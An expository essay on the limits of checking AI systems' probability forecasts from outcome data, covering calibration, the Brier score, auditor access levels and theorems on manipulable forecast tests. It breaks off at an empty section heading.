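# What outcome data alone can and cannot verify about an AI system's probabilities

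## What is being checked and what the checker has

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. AI systems now produce such forecasts for patients, storms and elections, and the obvious way to check them is to compare them with what happens. In the 1980s, statisticians were asking how much this comparison can show, at first about weather forecasters. Economists and computer scientists have since proved that some questions cannot be answered from a record of forecasts and outcomes, however long it is, and that answering others depends on how much access and computing power the checker has.

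Hospitals, weather forecasters and bettors now rely on AI systems' probabilities. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a 2025 survey that 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks, and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients. ECMWF, the European weather centre, began operating a new version of its AI ensemble model on 12 May 2026. An ensemble is a set of slightly different runs, and the share of runs with rain can serve as the probability of rain. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) found that, on questions about politics and the economy, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at such questions. *The AI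 Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

### Three claims about one number

Suppose an auditor holds a file on a program that estimates a patient's chance of living five years after a diagnosis. The setting comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), in which a medical board audits such a program. Each line of the file contains a description of a patient, the probability the program gave, and whether the patient was alive five years later. The program is a *predictor*, which here means anything that takes a case and returns a probability that an event will happen in it. *Outcome data* is the record of cases and what happened in each, with or without the probabilities stated beforehand. A case is positive if the event happened.

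One line of the file gives a patient a 0.7 probability of survival. The auditor might want to confirm *calibration*, meaning that the system's probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the patients given 0.7 lived. The patient will care more about whether 0.7 was right for her, which requires it to equal her *individual probability*, the probability that the event happens in this particular case given everything that describes it. A predictor that gets this right in every case has *individual calibration*. Or the auditor might want to confirm the system's *honesty*, meaning that 0.7 is the probability the system actually holds, whether or not it is accurate.

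A forecaster can easily have one of these without the others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005, and *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes his summary. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Both groups were badly miscalibrated, though they may well have believed their forecasts.

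Individual probability is the strangest of these notions, because a patient lives through her five years only once. If the program knows just her age and the shape of her tumour, many patients share her description, and 0.7 can mean the fraction of them who survive. But as Dwork and colleagues point out, modern predictors often use so much information about each person, such as genome-wide risk factors, that no two people share a description, so there is no group in which to measure that fraction. We can still suppose that each patient has a true probability of surviving and that her outcome is drawn from it. But those probabilities might all be 0 or 1, and an auditor cannot tell from observed outcomes alone whether they are.

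### Three predictors with perfect calibration

Write p(x) for the probability that a predictor returns for case x, and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. In the definition that Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever returns,

E[ y | p(x) = v ] = v.

A predictor is calibrated if, for every v, the average outcome among the cases given probability v is v. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the gap between v and the average outcome at v, averaged over all cases. A finite file of cases gives only an estimate of the ECE.

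Suppose the file contains 1,000 patients, of whom 700 lived. Three different predictors might have produced its forecasts. Predictor A returns 0.7 for every patient. Predictor B returns 1 for the 700 who lived and 0 for the 300 who died. Predictor C returns 0.9 for 500 patients, of whom 450 lived, and 0.5 for the other 500, of whom 250 lived.

| Predictor | Forecast | Patients | Lived | Frequency | Brier score |
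|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 700 | 700 | 1 | 0 |
| | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | |
| C | 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 0.5 | |

The frequency equals the forecast in every row, so all three predictors have perfect calibration and an ECE of zero in this file. A needs no information about any patient beyond the overall survival rate, while B predicts every patient's outcome correctly. Anybody could copy B's column from the outcomes after the event, so the auditor needs proof that the forecasts came first. Gopalan and Hu point out that, in general, a predictor that always returns the average outcome is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always returns the true probability.

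For a single patient who lived, A predicts 0.7, B predicts 1 and C predicts either 0.9 or 0.5. Calibration does not rule out any of these numbers, because each predictor groups the patients differently and each number is the correct average for its own group. A predictor can therefore be calibrated without being individually calibrated.

A calibrated forecast is still useful when the true probability is unknown. Gopalan and Hu consider someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who loses 0.1 if she carries it on a dry day and 0.9 if she leaves it at home on a wet one. If she knows the true probability of rain, her best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If she has only a calibrated forecast, her best policy is to treat the forecast as the true probability and apply the same threshold. But she cannot tell how much better she would do with a more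 informative forecast.

### What a score adds

To distinguish A, B and C, the auditor needs a score that also rewards information. The *Brier score* is the average of (y − p)², the squared gap between outcome and forecast, so lower is better. A scores (700 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.49) / 1,000 = 0.21. For C, the patients given 0.9 contribute 450 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 45, and those given 0.5 contribute 500 × 0.25 = 125. C therefore scores 170 / 1,000 = 0.17. B makes no errors, so it scores 0.

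The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it holds. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. (They count higher scores as better. Most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), counts lower as better, as the Brier score does.) The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let a forecaster hold probability q and report r. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

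q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q
= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only at r = q. A forecaster who holds 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9. The absolute error |y − r|, by contrast, rewards exaggeration, because the same forecaster expects 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1.

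This result is about incentives and does not let the auditor detect misreporting. The auditor computes (y − r)² from the outcome and the report, without using q. If a system had C's numbers but stated 0.7 for every patient, its expected score would be 0.04 worse, and its file would be identical to that of a system that has only the survival rate. The incentive also affects only a forecaster that aims for a good score, and the score does not establish whether the system does.

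Calibration and the Brier score can rank forecasters in opposite orders. In an example from Foster and Vohra, rain falls every second day. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated in the long run and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.1 before every dry day and 0.9 before every rainy day is miscalibrated, because the actual frequencies of rain on those days are 0 and 1, but has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.01. Most people would prefer the second forecast.

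*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains the index that ForecastBench uses. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the same as someone who gave 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. These figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier), which gives superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.097, the best AI systems (68.8) a very slightly worse one, and ordinary people (62.8) about 0.14. On the same formula, A would score 54 and C 59, but this doesn't show who is the better forecaster, because some questions are much harder than others.

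The difficulty of the questions is in fact the main obstacle to reading a score as a measure of truth. Gopalan and Hu split the expected squared error into two parts. Writing p* for the individual probability,

E(y − p)² = E(p − p*)² + E(y − p*)².

The first part is the distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, and the second is chance that no predictor could remove. The auditor sees only their sum. A's 0.21 could be 0 + 0.21, if every patient really had a 70% chance. It could be 0.04 + 0.17, if C's numbers were the true ones. Or it could be 0.21 + 0, if every patient's outcome was determined from the start and A's forecasts reflected none of the differences between patients. If the file has no forecasts other than A's, it is equally consistent with all three.

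If the checker also had the forecasts of a rival, B, with proof that they were made before the outcomes, it could reject the idea that every patient had an independent 70% chance. Under that idea, B would have matched all 1,000 outcomes by luck, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^265. This agrees with Foster and Vohra's conclusion that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate a single forecaster against an unknown process. To pass a forecaster because its score is as low as chance allows, the checker would have to know beforehand how random the outcomes are.

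Real comparisons are rarely so lopsided. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Results varied so much between questions that this margin is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead.

### What the auditor can get at

So far the auditor has had outcomes and stated probabilities, but an auditor may have less than that or much more. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four degrees of access for their medical board, and work on language models has made the activity inside the system important as a fifth kind of evidence.

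| What the auditor has | In the hospital audit | Terms in use |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Patients' files, and who was alive after five years | no-access |
| Outcomes with stated probabilities | The same files, each with the program's forecast | sample-access |
| Free queries | A forecast for any patient, real or invented | oracle-access, black-box |
| Code | The full program that computes the forecasts | code-access |
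| Internal activity | Intermediate values inside the network as it computes a forecast | gray-box if partial, white-box if full |

With only the outcomes, the auditor in the example knows that 700 of 1,000 patients lived and can compare this with a summary of the program's forecasts, such as their average. The auditor cannot check calibration, because the records don't show which probability the program gave each patient. If the records also include those probabilities, the auditor can compute calibration and the Brier score.

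Free queries let the auditor change one entry in a patient's description, such as age, and see whether the forecast changes. They also show what the program forecasts for kinds of patients missing from the file. But invented patients have no outcomes, so queries give the auditor only more forecasts. Access to the code gives the auditor more than queries do, because an auditor who can read A's program will find a single constant in it and need not infer this from its forecasts. Access to a large neural network's code helps less directly, because the output depends mostly on a vast array of numerical weights, which an auditor can run but can hardly interpret.

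Anyone who can run the weights can also record the internal activity, so the last two rows overlap. Internal activity gets its own row because researchers use it to assess forecasts without relying on the model's stated confidence. For example, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper, uses probes (small models that read a network's internal state) to estimate how likely a forecast is to be correct.

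The AI auditing literature groups this material a little differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts weights, architecture and full activations as white-box access, and puts source code, training data and a company's internal test results in a separate class, "outside-the-box". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses much the same categories. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties who examine the most advanced systems often have only black-box queries, at the developer's discretion, and deeper access is highly limited.

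## Calibration as the test of a forecaster, 1982 to 1998

The early theory of calibration assumes an auditor who has only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Its standard example is a weather forecaster who announces each evening the probability of rain for the next day. She has seen the weather on every earlier day, so each forecast can take account of how the previous ones turned out. This is forecasting with feedback, and most of the results below depend on it.

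### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what such a forecaster should expect of her own record. His forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability. She begins with a single probability distribution, Π, over every possible sequence of weather. Each evening she announces the chance of rain under Π, given everything she has learned so far.

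An auditor then picks some days on which to compare forecasts with weather, such as days with a forecast near 0.3, all Mondays, or days that follow rain. Dawid's only restriction is that the auditor must decide whether to include a day before learning its weather. Otherwise the auditor could pick only dry days and make almost any forecaster look bad. Dawid proved that, with probability one under Π, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on the chosen days shrinks to zero as the number of chosen days grows without limit. If the auditor picks the days with a forecast near some value v, this is calibration at v.

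The reason is that the forecaster's errors average zero given the past, and so they cancel. Suppose she forecasts 0.7. The error, outcome minus forecast, will be 0.3 if it rains and −0.7 if it doesn't, and by her own lights its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The same holds for every forecast, whatever happened before. The errors need not be independent, but they cannot systematically reinforce each other. When she makes a later forecast she already knows the earlier error, so the product of the two also has an expected value of zero. The variance of the total error is therefore just the sum of the daily variances, none of which can exceed 1/4. Over n chosen days the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000. (Dawid gets from here to "probability one" with a standard convergence theorem for martingales, which are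 running totals whose next step has an expected value of zero.)

The auditor's freedom to choose days makes this much more demanding than ordinary calibration. Dawid considers a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and initially treats all possible values of that chance as equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, her forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose each day actually has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Half of all days will be rainy, her forecasts will settle near 0.5, and she will be calibrated. But an auditor who picks the days that follow rain will find that it rained on 80% of them, while her forecasts for those days averaged 0.5.

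The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, because the errors average zero under her own distribution. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent and certain of being perfectly calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days. The theorem applies to the actual weather only if Π is the distribution that generates it. In that case the forecaster will be calibrated with probability one, whatever the distribution is. In *Prequential probability* (1999), Dawid and Vovk use this to justify requiring any valid forecaster to be calibrated. With a long enough record, an auditor who rejects miscalibrated forecasters runs little risk of rejecting an expert who knows the true probabilities.

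Without feedback, a coherent forecaster can lose even her own expectation of being calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider sets of events that the forecaster regards as interchangeable. Without learning earlier outcomes, she expects to be calibrated on such a set only if she also thinks the events are independent. Suppose a doctor believes that a new drug cures either everybody or nobody, with equal probability, and must make forecasts for 1,000 patients before seeing any results. She coherently gives each patient a 0.5 chance of being cured, but she is certain to be miscalibrated because the frequency of cures will be 0 or 1. If she learned each result before making the next forecast, she would switch to 0 or 1 after one patient and be right from then on. Five-year survival forecasts are closer to the case without feedback, since a hospital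 makes many of them before it learns how the earliest turned out.

Dawid thought his theorem counted against coherence as an ideal. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she gives tomorrow's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding, and that over many days 80% of the maximums exceed the temperatures she named. Anyone else would tell her to adjust her forecasts. But she gave long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, and Π already contains her response to every possible history, including this one. Adjusting would mean giving a second probability to the same event on the same information. In Dawid's words, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." He preferred to sacrifice some coherence, and suggested that people treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would treat a medical diagnosis program, which its users modify or discard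 once its predictions disagree with what happens. He saw no dilemma for the program itself, because nobody had supposed it to be infallible.

Kadane was less troubled, finding it reasonable to believe that one would be calibrated in the infinitely distant future. He pointed out that no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict a claim about a limit. That point is correct, but an auditor always has a finite record, so the bound on the standard deviation is more useful than the limit. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, an average gap of 0.05 over 10,000 chosen days would be at least ten standard deviations from zero.

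### Judging only the record

Dawid turned this way of checking forecasts into a general approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and called it "prequential", combining "predictive" and "sequential". The *prequential principle* is that any judgment of how well a forecaster agrees with reality should depend only on the forecasts she made and the outcomes that followed, not on how she made the forecasts or what she would have said had things gone differently.

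Suppose two forecasters both give a 0.5 probability of rain on Monday. It rains, and both give 0.8 for Tuesday. Had Monday been dry, the first would have given 0.2 for Tuesday and the second 0.8 again. Before Monday, the overall probability of rain on Tuesday was therefore 0.5 for the first forecaster and 0.8 for the second. A test that compared the weather with these initial probabilities would treat the forecasters differently, although their records are identical. Dawid and Vovk give a test of this kind as an example of a violation of the principle. Calibration satisfies the principle because the auditor can compute it from the record.

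The auditor can also use the record to work out how surprising an error is. Dawid and Vovk describe a test that adds up p(1 − p) over the forecasts to get the variance the total error should have. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 on 1,000 days and it rains on 660 of them. The variance is 1,000 × 0.21 = 210, so the standard deviation is about 14.5 days, and the shortfall of 40 rainy days is about 2.8 standard deviations. The auditor can conclude that something is probably wrong without knowing the rest of the forecaster's distribution.

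The principle does not restrict an auditor who has no access to a system's workings, since that auditor has only the record to judge by. But it requires the auditor to give the same verdict on a meteorologist and on someone who made up the same numbers.

### How nature defeats any fixed rule

Dawid's 1982 paper left open whether a coherent distribution could be calibrated whatever happened, and not merely in its owner's expectation. He thought it "doubtful, although not impossible". *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none could. In Oakes's example, an imaginary opponent sets the true probability of rain after seeing the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, the opponent makes the true probability x + 1/2, and otherwise 1 − x. A forecast of 0.3 then goes with a true probability of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 with 0.3. No forecast equals the true probability,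 so the frequencies cannot match the forecasts.

Some of the gaps in Oakes's construction are small, such as a forecast of 0.51 when the true probability is 0.49, and few auditors would notice them. In a comment on Oakes the same year, Dawid used a harsher rule under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The frequency of rain is then 1 on those days and 0 on all others, so the gap at every forecast, and therefore the expected calibration error, is at least 0.5. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the idea back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

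This works against every *deterministic* forecaster, meaning one whose forecast is completely fixed by what has happened so far. The rule (r + 1)/(n + 2) from Dawid's example is one such forecaster.

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | dry |
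| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | rain |

The pattern continues for ever. Every forecast of 1/2 precedes a dry day and every lower forecast precedes a rainy one.

The argument shows that no deterministic rule is calibrated on every sequence, even if the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. Anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance a sequence on which it will fail, and that sequence could occur by chance. The one in the last column of the table simply alternates between dry and rain. The argument doesn't show that a rule will do badly on the sequences that are likely to occur.

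A stronger objection is that the forecasts in the table are nearly right. From day 10 onwards they all lie between 0.45 and 0.5, and an auditor who put everything from 0.45 to 0.55 in one group would find rain on about half the days and be satisfied. But nature can make the forecasts fail with fixed groups too, by making it rain whenever the forecast falls in that group or a lower one and keeping it dry otherwise. The forecasts in every group then differ from the frequency of rain by at least 0.45.

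### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes on every possible sequence, provided she can draw her forecasts at random. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, the paper appeared seven years after the 1991 technical report, and several journals rejected it at once on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

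Hart offered the shortest proof in 1995, at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem. It treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose the forecaster wants an expected calibration error of at most 0.1. She has ten possible forecasts, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the game lasts 1,000 days. Each day she chooses a forecast and nature chooses rain or no rain, and both can base their choices on all the earlier forecasts and weather. At the end, she loses an amount equal to the calibration error of her record and nature gains the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*. The game is also finite, because a complete plan for either side specifies a move after every possible history, and the number of such plans is astronomically large but finite.

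Now suppose that nature has to announce its strategy before play begins. The strategy may involve chance. It might be to make rain 62% likely if it rained yesterday and 31% likely if it didn't. The forecaster then has an easy reply. Each day she works out the probability of rain from nature's strategy and the history so far, and rounds it to the nearest allowed forecast, so that 0.62 becomes 0.65 and 0.31 becomes 0.35. Rounding moves a forecast by at most 0.05. What remains is luck, and luck cancels for the same reason as in Dawid's theorem. The worst case is when she uses all ten forecasts equally often, 100 days each. The number of rainy days in each group then has a standard deviation of at most 5, which adds at most another 0.05 to the expected error. With N allowed forecasts and T days, Hart's bound is

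expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T),

which is 1/N when T = N³. For N = 10 this gives 0.1 after 1,000 days.

So far the forecaster has needed to know nature's strategy. The last step removes that need by swapping the order of play. It relies on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and which applies to finite zero-sum games in which both sides may randomise. If the forecaster has a reply to each of nature's strategies that keeps the expected error to at most 0.1, then she also has a single strategy that does so against all of them. The theorem is needed because such a swap is not valid in general, which Hart illustrates with the example that every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children.

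Matching pennies, a much simpler game, shows why randomising makes the difference. One player hides a coin with heads or tails facing up, and the other guesses which. If the guesser knows how likely the hider is to choose heads, she can be right at least half the time by naming the likelier side. Without that knowledge, she can still be right half the time by tossing a coin of her own. But if she guesses by a fixed rule that the hider knows, she can lose every round. Foster and Vohra make a similar point about weather forecasting in their 2011 survey: it is harder for a hostile nature to make many forecasters look bad at once than to do this to one. This helps a forecaster who randomises because she is, in effect, many forecasters.

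Hart proved that the strategy exists without constructing it. The proof also shows that the forecaster can carry it out by making a separate random draw each day, with odds that depend only on past weather and past forecasts. Greater precision takes much longer, and by this argument an error of 0.01 requires a million days.

### What nature may see

The guarantee depends on what information nature has when it picks the probability of rain. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) have the forecaster move first, by setting the probability of drawing each possible forecast. Nature sees these probabilities and picks a probability of rain. The forecast and the weather are then drawn at the same time.

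| What nature knows when it chooses today's weather | Can the forecaster guarantee calibration? |
|---|---|
| All past weather and forecasts | Yes |
| Also her method and today's odds | Yes |
| Also the forecast she has drawn today | No |

In the last case nature can use Dawid's rule again and make it rain whenever the forecast probability is below one half. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* points out that choosing a deterministic scheme at random each day doesn't help the forecaster if nature can see the resulting forecast. Vovk and Shafer describe randomisation as a way to hide the forecast from nature until the outcome is settled.

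Real forecasters usually publish before the event, so the guarantee applies to them only if their published forecasts don't affect the outcome. This is a safe assumption for rain, but it may not be for an election or a share price.

Small changes in the scoring remove the need for secrecy. Foster and Hart show in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration if the score blends each forecast with nearby ones, even when nature learns the forecast in advance. Gupta and Ramdas let the forecaster announce a narrow interval, such as 0.3 to 0.4, and judge her by whichever end is closer to the outcome. She then needs no randomness, and her error beyond a fixed tolerance shrinks faster than any randomised forecaster can guarantee in the ordinary game. I therefore would not rely much on the impossibility result for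 deterministic forecasters to stop ignorant forecasters from passing a calibration test.

### A procedure simple enough to run by hand

Foster and Vohra themselves gave an explicit algorithm, and Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* presents a version with only two forecasts, 1/4 and 3/4. The algorithm aims for a coarse kind of calibration, in which it rains on at most half of the days with a forecast of 1/4 and on at least half of the days with a forecast of 3/4. The forecaster keeps two running totals. The *excess* is the number of rainy days among the 1/4 days, minus half the number of 1/4 days. The *deficit* is half the number of 3/4 days, minus the number of rainy days among them. A positive total means that the corresponding forecast has so far missed its target.

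If the deficit is zero or negative, she forecasts 3/4, and if the excess is zero or negative, she forecasts 1/4. If both are positive, she chooses at random, forecasting 1/4 with probability deficit / (excess + deficit) and 3/4 otherwise. This makes her more likely to choose the forecast with the better record.

Suppose that after 100 days she has said 1/4 on 40 days, of which 26 were rainy, and 3/4 on 60 days, of which 27 were rainy. The excess is 26 − 20 = 6 and the deficit is 30 − 27 = 3. She therefore says 1/4 with probability 1/3 and 3/4 with probability 2/3. To follow her progress, add the squares of the two totals, which gives 36 + 9 = 45. If it rains, either the excess rises to 6.5 or the deficit falls to 2.5, and the expected sum of squares is

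⅓ × (6.5² + 3²) + ⅔ × (6² + 2.5²) = 45.25.

If it stays dry, either the excess falls to 5.5 or the deficit rises to 3.5, and the expected sum is

⅓ × (5.5² + 3²) + ⅔ × (6² + 3.5²) = 45.25.

Whatever nature chooses, the expected sum of the squared totals, counting negative totals as zero, grows by at most 1/4 a day, so after T days it is at most T/4. Each total is then typically no larger than √T/2, which is 50 days out of 10,000, and as a share of all days it approaches zero. If nature could see the draw, it would send rain after every forecast of 1/4 and sunshine after every forecast of 3/4, and the two totals together would grow by half a day every day.

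*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) builds a general method on the same idea of choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve. The procedure uses no data on clouds or air pressure, so it would work equally well for elections, or for patient survival if each outcome were known before the next forecast.

### What a pass is worth

Dawid's theorem implies that an expert who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass a long calibration test, and Foster and Vohra's implies that someone who knows nothing but has the right procedure will almost certainly pass too. A pass therefore gives the auditor no reason to favour one over the other. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes this as a problem of adverse selection, because the test cannot separate experts from uninformed forecasters who want a reputation for expertise. Such a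 forecaster needs to know only the test itself, according to *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015).

Failing the test is still informative, because an expert would be very unlikely to fail. Passing is also somewhat informative when the auditor has good reason to think that the forecaster wasn't trying to game the test. Someone who naively says 0.9 every day will fail in most climates.

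Feedback also affects whether a program can be sure of passing. If a program must give all 1,000 survival forecasts before anyone learns an outcome, and it has no idea whether 10% or 90% of the patients will live, its average forecast cannot be close to both figures. In at least one of the two cases, its expected calibration error will be 0.4 or more, whether or not it randomises. To be sure of passing, it would need to know at least roughly how many patients survive. A pass would demonstrate only that knowledge, since predictor A passed with nothing more.

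When a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, a calibrated record does not show that the forecaster knows anything about the weather. Checking additional sets of days, such as those that follow rain, does not help the auditor. Foster and Vohra's survey describes an extension of their theorem in which the ignorant forecaster is calibrated on every set in a list fixed in advance. The list can even be infinite and include every rule a computer could apply to past outcomes.

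## Tests that expose an uninformed forecaster, 2001 to 2013

An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test, so an auditor will want a stricter test that such a forecaster cannot reliably pass. Between 2001 and 2013, economists and computer scientists worked out when such a test exists. No such test exists if the auditor sees only one forecaster's daily forecasts, puts no limit on her computing power, and requires that anyone who knows the true probabilities almost certainly pass. Dropping one of these conditions makes better tests available, but many of them need more data than a real auditor has or stronger assumptions than the auditor can justify.

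### What a good test would do

A *test* is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from a record of forecasts and outcomes whether a forecaster passes or fails. A *finite* test ends after a set number of days. The *process* that generates the weather sets the probability of rain each day, which may depend in any way on the earlier weather. An informed forecaster reports those probabilities, and an uninformed one knows nothing about them.

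The auditor wants the test to *pass the truth*, meaning that an informed forecaster passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the weather, where ε is a small number such as 0.05. The auditor also wants uninformed forecasters to fail, but nobody can ensure this if the test is *manipulable*. With such a test, an uninformed forecaster can randomize her forecasts so that, on every possible sequence of weather, she passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε − δ, where δ is as small as she likes, so her guarantee is practically as good as an informed forecaster's.

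Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give an example of a weak test that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything about the weather. The auditor compares her average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. She keeps a running total of her forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. She forecasts 1 when the total is negative, 0 when it is positive and 0.5 when it is zero. If the first day is wet, the total becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. She then forecasts 1 until a dry day brings the total to 0.5, and 0 until a wet day brings it back to −0.5. The total is always 0.5 or −0.5 after the first day, so after 1,000 days her average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by only 0.0005.

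After the first day, this forecaster always says the weather is certain to repeat itself. An auditor could catch her by also failing anyone who gives rain no chance on a day when it rains, which an informed forecaster would never do. But she could then look for a strategy that passes the improved test.

### Why stricter tests do not help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that every finite test that passes the truth is manipulable, so an uninformed forecaster can always find a strategy that passes it. The proof follows Hart's minimax proof for calibration, except that the forecaster now scores 1 if she passes and 0 if she fails. If nature had to announce its strategy first, she could report the probabilities it implies, and she would pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε because the test passes the truth. The minimax argument then guarantees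 that she can also pass without knowing nature's strategy. Hart had to calculate how large a calibration error her reply would leave, but this proof needs no such calculation, so it holds whatever the other details of the test.

Olszewski and Sandroni restate the result in terms of money. Suppose an auditor pays a fee for forecasts and fines the forecaster $1 million if she fails a test that an informed forecaster fails with probability at most ε = 0.05. An informed forecaster expects to lose at most $50,000 in fines, so she will accept a fee of $50,000. An uninformed forecaster will accept any fee above $50,000, even if she assumes the worst possible weather. A larger fine raises the fee that both require by the same amount, so no contract of this kind attracts only informed forecasters.

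Waiting longer does not help the auditor either. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests without a deadline, in which the auditor may fail the forecaster on any day, using only the forecasts and weather up to that day. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, let the auditor judge the whole infinite record. His theorem covers every test that is a Borel function, which includes any rule built in countably many steps from conditions on finite parts of the record. It also holds if the forecaster predicts the whole next week each day.

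Shmaya found two exceptions, neither of which a real auditor could use. One is a rule so irregular that its existence depends on the axiom of choice. The other uses forecasts about an event that no finite record can settle, such as whether it will rain on infinitely many days.

These results establish that a passing strategy exists. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) points out that they do not show how to construct it. The forecaster can use Foster and Vohra's explicit procedure to pass a calibration test, but she may have no procedure she can run for an arbitrary test.

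### Asking about days that never came

None of the manipulable tests so far uses what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different. To use this information, an auditor can demand a complete *theory* before the first day, with a forecast for every day after every possible history. The theory might give a 90% chance of rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet, and the auditor may use that forecast even if Monday turns out dry.

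In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) used complete theories to build the first test that passes the truth and is not manipulable. The test relies on an uncountable collection of infinite weather sequences. A process has no chance of producing any sequence in the collection except those to which it individually gives positive probability. If the weather follows a sequence in the collection, the forecaster passes only if her theory gave that exact sequence positive probability. An informed forecaster is certain to pass. An uninformed forecaster can choose her theory at random in any way, but only countably many sequences will have any chance of receiving positive probability, so she is certain to fail on the rest of the collection.

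Dekel and Feinberg needed the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, to prove that their collection exists. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that does not need this assumption. But both tests exclude a forecaster who works out each day's probability as she goes along and has no theory to submit. A program that nobody updates is better suited to these tests because its code fixes a forecast for every history.

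However, even a complete theory is not enough when the auditor's file is finite. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) showed that under any test that passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an uninformed forecaster can choose a number of days, however large, and almost certainly avoid failing until then. If the auditor stops on day 1,000,000, the test becomes finite, and the minimax argument works for finite tests even when the auditor has the whole theory. Tests that use complete theories eventually catch the uninformed forecaster, but she can delay this past the end of any file whose length she knows.

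It is also unclear how often the uninformed forecaster would fail even with unlimited data. In the 2009 test, she fails on a set of sequences that is large in a topological sense. But the same paper on strategic manipulation shows that, for any probability distribution over sequences, she has a strategy that will probably pass on sequences whose total probability is as close to 1 as she likes.

### Setting forecasters against each other

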